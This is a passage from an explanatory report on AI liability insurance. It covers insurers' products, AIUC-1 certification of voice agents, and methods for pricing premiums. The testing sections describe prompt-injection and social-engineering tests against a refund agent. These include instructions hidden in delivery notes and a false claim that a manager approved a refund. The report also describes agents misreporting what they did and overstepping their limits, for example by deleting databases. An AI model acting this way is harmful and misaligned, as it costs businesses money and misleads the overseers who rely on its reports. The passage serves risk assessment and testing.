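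The January announcement also broadened the policy to cover claims from "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors" by AI agents. An escalation error happens when an agent handles a case by itself that it should have passed to a person. The policy also covers:

- outsiders' financial losses from inaccurate answers
- defamation and disclosure of confidential information
- privacy claims where nobody hacked the system
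- damage to other people's property
- legal costs and some fines from investigations under AI laws

These headings all cover claims by outsiders or investigations by regulators, so the online shop whose agent deleted its order database could not claim its own losses under them. It would still need cyber cover for system failure.

### When an error counts as underperformance

Under the original policy, the insurer paid for a mistake only if it judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

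It is unclear how far the newer wording for agents keeps this condition. Armilla calls the expanded policy "all-risks", which usually means a policy covers everything it does not exclude. But the product page still describes claims that depend on the agent's measured performance. In one example, a procurement firm's agent falls below its agreed order accuracy and places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims for their extra costs.

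The choice of measure could decide such a claim. Suppose the policy pays only if fewer than 97% of orders are correct. The agent places 999 orders correctly and sends the thousandth, worth $2 million, to the wrong supplier. Its accuracy is 99.9%, so the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover the loss. If the agent had got 50 of the 1,000 orders wrong, its accuracy would have been 95% and it would have met the condition for payment, even if the mistakes cost very little. A buyer worried about a single large mistake would be better protected by wording that covers individual errors, or by a measure based on the value of orders.

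### Whether Armilla would have paid Air Canada

Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. The policy did not exist in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. In a similar case today, the policy would almost certainly pay nothing for a single claim like Moffatt's, though it might pay if the chatbot had misled thousands of passengers.

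The claim is of the type the policy covers, because Moffatt, an outsider, lost money after relying on a false answer. It is harder to show that the chatbot performed below the agreed level. If the airline and Armilla had agreed that the chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly, five wrong answers in every 100 would be normal, and the one Moffatt received could have been among them. Nothing in the case shows whether the chatbot was performing unusually badly.

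An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the chatbot answers 1 million questions a year, including 10,000 about bereavement fares, and normally gets 95% right on every subject. An update then makes every answer about bereavement fares wrong. The chatbot's overall accuracy falls only to about 94%. The insurer might not consider that underperformance, even though 10,000 passengers received false information. If the policy measured answers about fares separately, the failure would be obvious.

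Moffatt's claim would also have been too small for Armilla's policy to pay. The policy covers only losses above a deductible, and although Armilla gives no standard figure, most corporate policies have deductibles far higher than C$812.

The result could be different if 10,000 passengers had received the same answer, since their C$6.5 million in damages would be close to Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model. In a similar example from Armilla, a retailer's chatbot promises refunds that the retailer does not offer, and customers bring a class action. Armilla says its policy would pay the settlement and agreed defence costs within the limit. It does not mention an accuracy measure in this example, but adds that coverage depends on the policy's wording.

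### Dividing a loss between two policies

When a company has both a cyber policy and an AI policy, each insurer may argue that the other should cover a loss. Chaucer and Armilla introduced a package in February 2026, Vanguard AI, to prevent this. Chaucer provides the cyber and technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, with $10 million in cyber limits. Armilla provides a separate AI policy with limits of $25 million or more.

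Under the package, Chaucer's policy pays first for hacking, ransomware, system outages and failures in technology services. Armilla's policy covers AI errors when no cyber event has occurred. A claim would probably go to Chaucer's policy if a prompt injection attack made a chatbot reveal customers' data, and to Armilla's if the chatbot leaked the data by mistake. The companies have agreed on rules for dividing a claim by type of harm when an incident involves both a cyber event and an AI error, but the announcement does not include them.

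The package is most useful to a company that would otherwise buy from two unrelated insurers. Chaucer also has a financial interest in Armilla's policy, so it has less reason to shift claims from one policy to the other. The buyer still has to check that no type of loss falls outside both policies.

### HSB's cover for small businesses

HSB, a US insurer owned by Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. HSB says the policy covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that result from a company's use of AI. ISO's broadest AI exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for the same kinds of harm from the commercial general liability (CGL) policy.

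HSB's examples are ordinary accidents. An AI-controlled air conditioning system leaves water on a floor, and somebody slips. An appliance shop employee uses a chatbot to write installation instructions for a dishwasher, and the dishwasher floods a home. HSB's product page adds a cleaning robot that hits a customer. The landlord whose heating agent let the pipes freeze would also have a good claim under this cover, because the burst pipes damaged a tenant's stock.

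HSB's announcement mentions no accuracy measure. The owner of the cleaning robot would only have to show that somebody was claiming for an injury it caused, not that the robot had become worse at avoiding people. But the cover does not pay for a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. Armilla's policy and HSB's cover therefore complement each other more than they compete.

HSB sells this cover through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies, so a small business cannot buy it directly from HSB. HSB's launch announcement said that regulators still had to approve the cover. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, lists it as available in all US states. He writes that partner insurers can decide for themselves whether to accept a customer for limits up to $100,000, but does not say whether HSB would agree to higher limits.

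With a $100,000 limit, the contractor whose AI-drafted safety plan led to an $800,000 claim would still owe $700,000. The arrangement also lets an insurer attach CG 40 47 to a policy and then charge the customer extra for HSB's cover, which may restore only part of what the exclusion removed. Before paying, the customer should compare the new cover's limit with that of the CGL policy.

### AI wording in existing policies

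Several insurers have taken the simpler approach of changing policies their customers already buy. Counterpart (2025), a US firm that sells insurance to small businesses, extended its AI wording to all its professional liability products in November 2025. The wording covers errors by AI tools that the customer built or got from somebody else. A consultant could claim under it if a client sued over a report containing facts that an AI tool had invented. Counterpart does not give the limits or exclusions in its announcement.

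Wording like this is valuable even if it doesn't raise the policy's limit, because it settles whether the policy covers AI at all. But AI claims usually share that limit with all the customer's other claims, and the insurer may also set a much lower sublimit, which is a maximum for one kind of loss. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Lockton sells Armilla's policy, so it benefits from the comparison.

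The broker Founder Shield adds "AI malfunction and hallucination" to professional services policies, according to The Star. For an extra premium, a customer can extend the cover to events such as an AI system over-ordering stock. This is close to the patio heater case, but The Star does not say whether the policy would pay for the customer's own unsold stock or only for a client's. If it covers only a client's stock, the retailer would recover nothing.

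In April 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized companies, introduced a cyber policy called Prime One that covers AI-related incidents, including unauthorised use of a company's AI systems. The policy also covers system failure and data restoration, which would matter most if an agent deleted its owner's database. It offers limits of up to $10 million to US companies with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion, and Chaucer Insurance Company carries the risk (Cowbell, 2026).

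Insurers have also added AI wording to more specialised policies. AXA XL has added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy, according to GARP, a professional association for risk managers. In September, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, the latest step in a rollout announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Policies like CFC's are meant for disputes over matters such as patents and copyright, so they are unlikely to cover losses from an agent's faulty order or wrong advice.

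### Newer entrants

Testudo, another start-up from Lloyd's programme for new ideas, began selling generative AI liability cover in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour. Testudo asks which company supplies the underlying model, what the customer uses AI for and what the business does. Armilla instead bases its price on a technical review of each system. Testudo's method is more convenient, but an insurer cannot learn from a few general questions whether a particular agent often makes mistakes.

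Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. Hinton reports that Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. The amount it raised is less than half the coverage Armilla offers a single customer, so Harbor would need insurers or much more capital to promise similar limits.

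In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate agent liability policy for smaller firms, which Rosanes describes as covering situations outside standard cyber and CGL policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also insures AI agents, including through a policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents.

### What insurers refuse to cover

Armilla does not cover anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health applications, according to The Star. Wrong answers there can cause serious injury or death, and one claim could exhaust a large policy limit. Armilla nevertheless named healthcare as a priority sector in its January 2026 announcement. Both can be true if it covers tasks such as scheduling or billing. A hospital should ask about each use of AI separately, because an agent that books appointments may qualify while one that advises patients on symptoms does not.

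Tom Graham, head of partnerships at Chaucer, told the Financial Times that the insurer would not cover AI it considered too prone to breakdown. The companies that most need the cover may therefore be unable to buy it.

Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offered to cover "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. An insurer that examines each model before covering it is unlikely to be able to cover a tool that the employer does not know about. An employee who pastes clients' records into an unapproved chatbot could therefore create a liability that the company's new AI policy does not cover, and an AI exclusion might prevent its older policies from covering it too.

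A company also can't easily avoid these questions by insuring an agent as an employee. Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, told The Star about a commercial property firm that tried to do this but had to use a special policy instead. Business policies commonly cover mistakes that employees make at work, but an insurer that priced a policy for human staff did not expect one worker to deal with thousands of customers at once. Dawson did not name the firm or its insurer, and his company sells special policies of this kind.

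### The main products compared

The table shows the terms that sellers have made public. "Not stated" means that their announcements and product pages give no figure or list.

| Product | Main buyers | Maximum limit | What makes it pay | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | AI vendors and companies using AI | Not stated | An AI error or a missed accuracy measure | Environmental harm; other exclusions not stated |
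| Mosaic with aiSure | AI vendors | €15 million | A model misses its guaranteed accuracy | Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment |
| Armilla's liability policy | AI vendors and companies using AI | $25 million, with $5 million per model | A claim or investigation over underperforming AI | Medical diagnostics, mental health and the buyer's own losses |
| HSB's AI liability cover | Small and medium-sized US businesses | Not stated | A lawsuit over injury, property damage or defamation and similar harm | Customers' purely financial losses |
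| Counterpart's AI wording | Small US businesses | Not stated | A professional liability claim involving AI | Not stated |
| Cowbell Prime One | US companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion | $10 million | An AI-related cyber incident | Not stated |

Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that the two companies expect cyber and E&O policies to fill the gaps in Mosaic's cover. An AI vendor that bought only Mosaic's cover would have a guarantee of its model's accuracy but no cover for a data breach.

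### Demand and the size of the market

An October 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that nine in ten saw a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Armilla cites the figure in its marketing. The survey is good evidence of interest, but buyers who see a need for the cover may not be willing to pay its price.

Purchasing contracts may create firmer demand for AI insurance. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* says that large US companies are making this insurance a standard condition when they buy AI products. If that is right, a vendor might buy a policy to win a customer even if it thought a claim was unlikely. Armilla doesn't say how many companies or contracts are involved, and it sells the insurance that would meet the condition.

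Deloitte estimated that insurers would collect US$80 million in AI insurance premiums in 2025 and US$4.77 billion in 2032, according to Hemmadi. The Star describes the 2032 figure as the most that the market could reach. Reaching it would require premiums to grow by almost 80% a year for seven years. The market would still be only about a third of the size of today's cyber insurance market, which Insurance Insider puts at more than $15 billion. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, thinks AI insurance could eventually become larger than cyber insurance.

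Sales figures are much harder to find. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Hemmadi that business had been brisk in the weeks after the launch, but gave no figures. Counterpart says it has placed more than 28,000 policies of all kinds, but does not say how many include its AI wording. None of the sellers in the table appears to have published its premium income from AI cover.

Information on claims is just as limited. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that performance cover already has a claims history, but did not say how many claims insurers had paid. Both situations Berger described involved performance cover. No seller appears to have reported paying a liability claim over an AI agent's mistake.

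## How an AI agent is tested before it is insured

Insurers have almost no claims data on how often AI agents fail, so some want test results before they offer cover. The best-known example is a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes voice software that companies use to build agents for customer support, sales and scheduling.

ElevenLabs (2026) announced the policy on 11 February 2026. To qualify, the company had to earn a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

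### Who the ElevenLabs policy insures

The announcement doesn't make clear whether the policy insures ElevenLabs, its customers or both. ElevenLabs says its voice agents can now be insured "just like any other employee" and that certification gives its partners the insurance they need. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the policy can underwrite the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. That description doesn't establish who can make a claim.

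Suppose a hotel's voice agent wrongly tells a guest that a booking is refundable, and the guest sues the hotel. If the policy insures the hotel, the hotel can claim directly. If it insures only ElevenLabs, it would pay only if somebody held ElevenLabs responsible, and ElevenLabs' contract with the hotel may limit that responsibility.

Insurance Journal reported in July 2025 that AIUC offered liability cover to both AI vendors and their customers. But ElevenLabs invites its customers to get their own AIUC-1 certificates. It says that agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said in the announcement that insurers were offering cover to those who earn the certification. A hotel without its own certificate may therefore not be protected by ElevenLabs' policy.

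ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the policy's limit, price or exclusions. In 2025, AIUC said its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and had the backing of "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That figure applied to AIUC's policies in general, so ElevenLabs' limit could be much lower. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mention insurance through Lloyd's of London, but Lloyd's is a marketplace, so this doesn't identify the insurer either.

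### Whether the policy was the first of its kind

AI insurance policies existed before ElevenLabs announced its own, which it calls "first-of-its-kind" and which TBPN Digest covered in *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Munich Re had sold cover for AI models since 2018, and Armilla had extended its liability policy to agents' mistakes a few weeks before ElevenLabs' announcement.

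ElevenLabs also makes the narrower claim that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents. This may well be true, but it only makes ElevenLabs the first customer of one scheme. The policy's link to a published standard is more unusual. Kvist made this point when AIUC launched, saying in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) that no other AI insurance start-up was building a comparable standard for agents.

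### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC set out the requirements in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The version released on 15 July has 51 active requirements in six areas. ElevenLabs earned its certificate under an earlier version.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
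| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to trick the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Some of the 51 requirements are optional, including one to flag risky answers for human review, and whether others apply depends on what the agent can do.

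Companies must provide evidence such as written policies, system settings, activity logs and test reports. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. But the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

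Only six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test how the agent behaves. These tests cover attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, made-up answers, tool use, and any further risks identified for that particular agent. Most of the other requirements concern the company's safeguards and procedures, so a certificate reflects how the company manages its agent as much as how often the agent makes mistakes.

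### How the tests are run and scored

Once the company has chosen which agent to certify, AIUC helps it fix any gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. AIUC then tests the agent, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, but the tests must take place at least every three months.

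In an attack test, the tester gives the agent an input designed to make it misbehave and then checks what it does. The tester might try to persuade the agent to ignore its rules, or hide instructions in a document it will read. ElevenLabs says the scenarios are modelled on documented failures of real AI systems.

The requirements for these tests don't set a pass mark. For attack tests, AIUC expects the company to record the results, put somebody in charge of fixing each weakness and set deadlines based on its severity. The company grades severity according to its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could treat the same weakness differently.

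Zeno.FM's notes suggest a stricter rule, that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". Without a published scoring method, a buyer can't tell whether an agent that failed three of 5,835 tests would get a certificate, or whether it could be fixed and retested.

### An example: a refund agent

Requirement D003 concerns "tool calls", the commands an agent sends to other software, such as a payment system. The company should allow only approved tools, check the details of each command before it runs, set limits on transactions and keep a log. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is optional.

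Under requirement D004, outside experts test the agent at least every three months by trying to make it take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or make decisions beyond its role. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier release, says the test report must show which risks the experts tested, how they tested them, what they found and how the company is fixing the problems.

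AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. If an online shop lets its agent refund up to $200, a tester might pose as a customer and claim that a manager has approved a $900 refund. In other tests, the tester could put an instruction in an order's delivery notes telling the agent to send the refund to a different account, or ask the agent for another customer's address.

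The tester needs the log as well as the conversation. The agent could falsely tell the customer that the $900 was on its way when the payment system had blocked it, so the shop would not have paid out the money. Or the agent could politely refuse the refund after it had already sent it. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to rely on records of what an agent did, because a model's own account of its reasoning may be wrong.

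These two requirements would help more with some of the losses described earlier than with others. Blocking commands that delete live databases would have protected the online shop's order records. But the retailer's agent stayed within its spending limit when it ordered too many patio heaters, so it could have passed every test of unauthorised purchases and still made that order.

### What happens when the model changes

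Many agents run on a model from another company, which may replace or update it between tests. Under requirement E004, a company must decide which changes need formal approval, name a person to approve each one and keep a record. AIUC's list of such changes includes choosing a different model, making major changes to the agent's main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% change in test performance.

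The company must then run its own tests on the changed system before using it. Neither requirement includes an immediate outside test, so up to three months could pass before outsiders test the new version.

The 10% figure is only an example, but it would miss some serious problems. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% is well under 10%, yet the agent would make five times as many mistakes, or 50,000 per million answers instead of 10,000. A company that chose a new model would need approval anyway, so the greater danger is an update the company doesn't know about, which it may notice only if it keeps testing the agent.

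AIUC gave regulators on the Financial Stability Board stricter advice for banks and other financial firms. It recommended reassessing the affected parts of a system after a material change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or other components. AIUC-1 itself does not require this.

### How Armilla's assessment differs

Armilla also reviews each system before it offers cover. Its liability policy originally paid only when an AI performed below initial expectations, so Armilla and its customer needed to know how accurate the system was at the start.

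AIUC-1 applies a common set of requirements to many agents, which helps a buyer compare vendors. Armilla's starting figure applies to one system and may later determine whether a claim is paid. If that figure was too low, a chatbot could get noticeably worse without triggering the policy.

A chatbot's usual accuracy and its resistance to attack need different kinds of tests. The best way to measure usual accuracy is to check the chatbot's answers to a random sample of real customer questions. Attack tests are better at finding weaknesses that a fraudster could use. A chatbot could resist every attack and still give customers the wrong refund rules, or answer ordinary questions perfectly and still reveal private data to someone who tricked it.

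Armilla's partner Chaucer has said it won't cover AI that it considers too prone to breakdown, so an Armilla review can presumably end in a refusal. But AIUC helps companies fix gaps before the test, so a company that would have failed at first could still get a certificate, and its agent might be safer as a result.

### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs has said how many tests its agents took, but not how many they failed. Even if they passed every test, there would be a limit to what that could prove.

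Suppose each test is independent and the agent has the same chance, p, of failing each one. The chance of passing all 5,835 is (1 − p)^5,835. If p were 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the agent would still pass every test about 5% of the time. Passing them all therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.05%. At that rate, an agent that handled a million calls would fail on about 500 of them.

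Several things would make the result weaker:

- **Some failures.** If the agents had failed 12 tests, the upper limit would rise to about 0.33%, or 3,300 failures in a million calls.
- **Separate risks.** The tests average about 417 for each of the 14 categories. With no failures in 417 tests, the upper limit for that category is about 0.7%. ElevenLabs has not said how it divided the tests.
- **Similar tests.** If the testers had reworded 200 basic attacks about 29 times each, an agent that resisted one version would probably resist the others. In the worst case the tests would tell an insurer no more than 200 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 1.5%.

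Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million calls, a tester would need about three million independent tests without a failure.

A bigger problem is that attack tests are not a random sample of real calls. Most callers aren't trying to trick the agent, so its failure rate may be far higher under attack than on ordinary calls. But ordinary callers do things that testers may not think of, such as asking about two bookings at once over a bad line. The figure of 500 failures therefore shows only how much uncertainty remains after 5,835 perfect results, and is not a forecast for ElevenLabs.

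Attackers make forecasting even harder, because they don't choose their methods at random. A fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again and may share it, so an agent that fails one test in 5,835 could fail thousands of times in a week.

Before an insurer can turn test results into a premium, it has to estimate both how many failures there will be and how much each will cost. If 500 callers each lost the C$650.88 that the tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt in damages, the total would be about C$325,000. A single call in which an agent revealed a company's entire customer list could cost more.

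### What the certificate covers

ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents. That is over 500 for every test, so the tests can't have examined each customer's agent. They can show how the platform and its safeguards performed in the versions AIUC tested.

After an agent is tested, customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools. Suppose a letting agency certifies a voice agent that answers questions about flats. Two months later, it lets the agent take deposits and change appointments. The agent can now send money to the wrong place, which it could not do when it passed. The certificate may still be valid, but the new setup is untested unless the agency has tested it.

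AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that tests of an underlying model cannot establish whether a particular company has set up its agent safely, and that certification does not guarantee safety. This fairly describes AIUC-1's limits, though it is more cautious than ElevenLabs' statement that the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment".

The company seeking the certificate also has a good deal of control over what is tested. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which systems to submit and which tools and data to include. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the annual certificate.

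A buyer should also ask the insurer which agents the policy covers and whether the policyholder must report major changes. The policy might cover any agent on the platform, only certified agents, or only the version that AIUC tested. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include these terms, so the letting agency could not tell from it whether the policy would cover a misdirected deposit.

### AIUC's conflict of interest

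AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares it to credit rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debt. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC could face similar pressure to pass vendors, because a vendor that fails may not buy insurance or come back for another certificate.

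The outside auditors provide some protection. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant. But the vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. They also do not run the attack tests, which give the most direct evidence of how an agent behaves.

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business gives them a reason to test honestly, because AIUC itself would suffer if certified agents caused losses. A credit rating agency did not have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted, so AIUC's position is different if it bears a substantial share of the claims.

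AIUC has a large financial interest in persuading companies they need such cover. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Kvist told Goldman that insurance for AI agents could be a $500 billion market by 2030. Deloitte estimates that premiums for all AI insurance will total less than a hundredth of that in 2032.

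AIUC is also trying to influence how the whole industry assesses agents. Its employee Cristian Trout is the lead author of a July 2026 report on AI insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), and three of the other 36 authors also work there. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to consider which standards a customer has met and to use test scores when they set prices. It also suggests that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, and possibly make them a minimum requirement for cover. Any of these changes could bring AIUC more business.

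Trout and colleagues argue that agents improve too quickly for insurers to wait for years of claims data, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Tests can at least cover the agents that companies use now. Staff of QBE, Generali and the broker Aon helped write the report and have their own reasons to want reliable tests, although, according to the report, its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

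AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside testing. It warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence", where many companies trust the same flawed test. That risk would apply to AIUC-1 if it became as widely used as the company hopes.

### Who carries the risk

AIUC's argument about incentives depends on how much of each claim it would pay, and it has not raised enough money to pay large claims by itself. A consultant's blog post, Neely (2026), *AIUC $40m*, reported in September that the company had raised $40 million, but did not say whether that included the first $15 million. Even if the full $40 million were available for claims, it would not cover one loss at the $50 million maximum that AIUC advertised in 2025.

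The insurers behind the policies must therefore carry most of the risk of a very large claim. If AIUC works like a managing general agent, it earns fees or commission for arranging the cover. It could lose money when claims are high, because such firms often receive a share of the profits and insurers can stop working with them. But it would lose much less than a company that paid the claims itself, and it would collect its fees long before anybody knew whether the tests were good enough.

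The insurers have a stronger reason to check AIUC's work, because they would pay for its mistakes. They could ask for the number of failures in each category, have another firm repeat some of the tests, or require AIUC to pay a fixed share of every claim. AIUC may already have agreed to such terms, but neither its submission to the Financial Stability Board nor ElevenLabs' announcement describes any.

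## How premiums are set with almost no claims history

An insurer usually prices a policy from what similar customers have cost it in the past. It multiplies the frequency of claims (how often they happen) by their severity (how much they cost on average) to get the expected loss. It then adds its expenses, a profit and a charge for uncertainty.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops against claims from customers who hurt themselves there. In a typical year, 20 of the shops have a claim, and the average claim costs $30,000, so the expected loss per shop is 2% of $30,000, or $600. If the insurer adds $250 for expenses, $50 for profit and $100 in case its estimate is too low, each shop pays $1,000.

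Suppose an insurer has covered AI agents at 50 companies for a year and has had no claims. The true claim rate could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 6% a year, because even at the high end, a year without claims would happen about one time in 20. The insurer also has to guess how much a claim would cost. If it guesses $30,000, the expected loss could be anything up to about $1,750 per company a year.

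### Why past claims are a poor guide to agents

Insurers often don't know which of their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025, many found the questions hard to answer because they had few AI claims to draw on and collected little information about customers' use of AI when selling policies.

Even a good claims record would soon be out of date. At the pace that Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone will grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so by the end of the year agents will be doing jobs that nobody gave them when the insurer set the premium.

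Losses may also be becoming less frequent per use but more severe. AIUC estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over those two years. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from a chatbot giving a false refund rule to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer relying on 2023 data might therefore charge too much for small errors and too little for large ones. Trout and colleagues, who report the estimate, warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions.

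The losses a model causes also depend on what it is used for. If an agent deletes a database in a test environment, somebody restores it and carries on, but if it deletes a bank's payment records, the bank may face claims from thousands of customers. A premium based on the average loss across both uses would be too high for the first and too low for the second.

Li adds that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not always behave the same way in the same situation. An insurer may therefore learn little from a claim.

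Insurers can price a risk with little claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, although they had very few accidents to study. But nuclear technology changes more slowly than AI agents do. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear technology and about eight months for AI agents.

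### Using test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers estimate losses partly from tests of each agent. They set out a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They give no values for the terms. The table applies the formula to an online bank's customer service agent, with hypothetical figures.

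| Term | What it measures | Main evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a harmful error | Similar human errors and attack tests | $150 |
| Probability | Chance of a harmful error each time someone uses the agent | Tests on ordinary tasks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses the agent | Usage records | 200,000 conversations a year |
| System specification | The agent's design and safeguards | Audits and questionnaires | × 0.8 |
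| Sector | How costly errors are in that industry | The customer's business | × 1.5 |
| Accumulation loading | The risk that many customers claim at once | Disaster scenarios | × 1.2 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's share of the premium | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The first three terms give 20 harmful errors a year at $150 each, or $3,000. The next three raise this to $4,320. Dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $4,800.

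Insurers can estimate the severity of many AI errors, meaning how much they would cost, from cases that don't involve AI. If a chatbot copies a protected text, for instance, the legal claim is much like the one that would follow if an employee did the same. Testers can also attack the system to see how bad an error could get, for example by trying to extract its most sensitive data.

But the formula uses the average cost of a harmful error, and attack tests only help find the maximum. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the bank's harmful errors costs $500,000 instead of $150. The average cost then rises to about $650, and the expected yearly loss rises from $3,000 to about $13,000. Such an error would occur about once in 10 million conversations, which is too rare for any realistic number of tests to measure its frequency.

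An insurer can test a customer's agent on ordinary tasks to help estimate the probability of a claim. Unlike industry-wide claims data, these tests measure that agent as it works now. But many people who get a wrong answer never complain, let alone sue. The insurer still needs claims experience to estimate what share of errors will turn into claims.

**Exposure.** Insurers commonly use a company's revenue or size to measure its exposure, but an agent's workload can change much faster than either. AIUC's partners have seen AI use jump when a company moves from a trial to full deployment. If the bank's agent went from 200,000 conversations a year to 2 million, the expected loss would rise tenfold, even with no change in the bank's revenue.

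Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from the companies that supply the models, much as some car insurers record how customers drive. Suppliers could also report which model version a customer uses and how often its agent moves money. The suppliers would have to cooperate, and customers might not want an insurer to see so much of their business.

An underwriter would look at the system's specification, including whether the agent deals with the public, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The Insurance Services Office already does something similar for fire. It scores communities' fire protection on a scale of up to 105.5 points, and property insurers charge less where the score is better.

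Good safeguards could earn a substantial discount. Trout and colleagues report price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. A 25% discount would cut the bank's premium from $4,800 to $3,600. However, they acknowledge that it is hard to quantify how much safeguards reduce losses. An insurer without claims data has little basis for multiplying the premium by 0.8 rather than 0.6.

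The broker Lockton warned in November that human safeguards were becoming less effective as agents made transactions by themselves, which could change underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). A discount for having an employee approve each payment makes little sense if the employee approves hundreds an hour without reading them.

The formula also has no separate term for expenses, which can be large when an insurer tests every agent. If expenses took another 30% of the bank's premium, the insurer would divide $4,320 by 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the premium would be $7,200.

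### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method, which prices a single task done for a single customer. It relies on the task's trace, the record of every step the agent took. The first formula gives the expected claim:

L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- **L** is the amount the insurer expects to pay.
- **p** is the probability that the task leads to a claim.
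- **v** is a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the records show that the agent caused the loss.
- **ρ** is the share of the covered loss that the customer keeps.
- **S** is the size of the loss if something goes wrong.
- **D** is the deductible.
- **C** is the limit on what the policy covers.
- **E** means the average over all the possible sizes of loss.

Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $25,000 limit. Subtracting the deductible leaves $40,000, which the limit reduces to $25,000. If v is 0.9 and ρ is 0.1, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $25,000, or $405.

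The second formula turns this into a premium:

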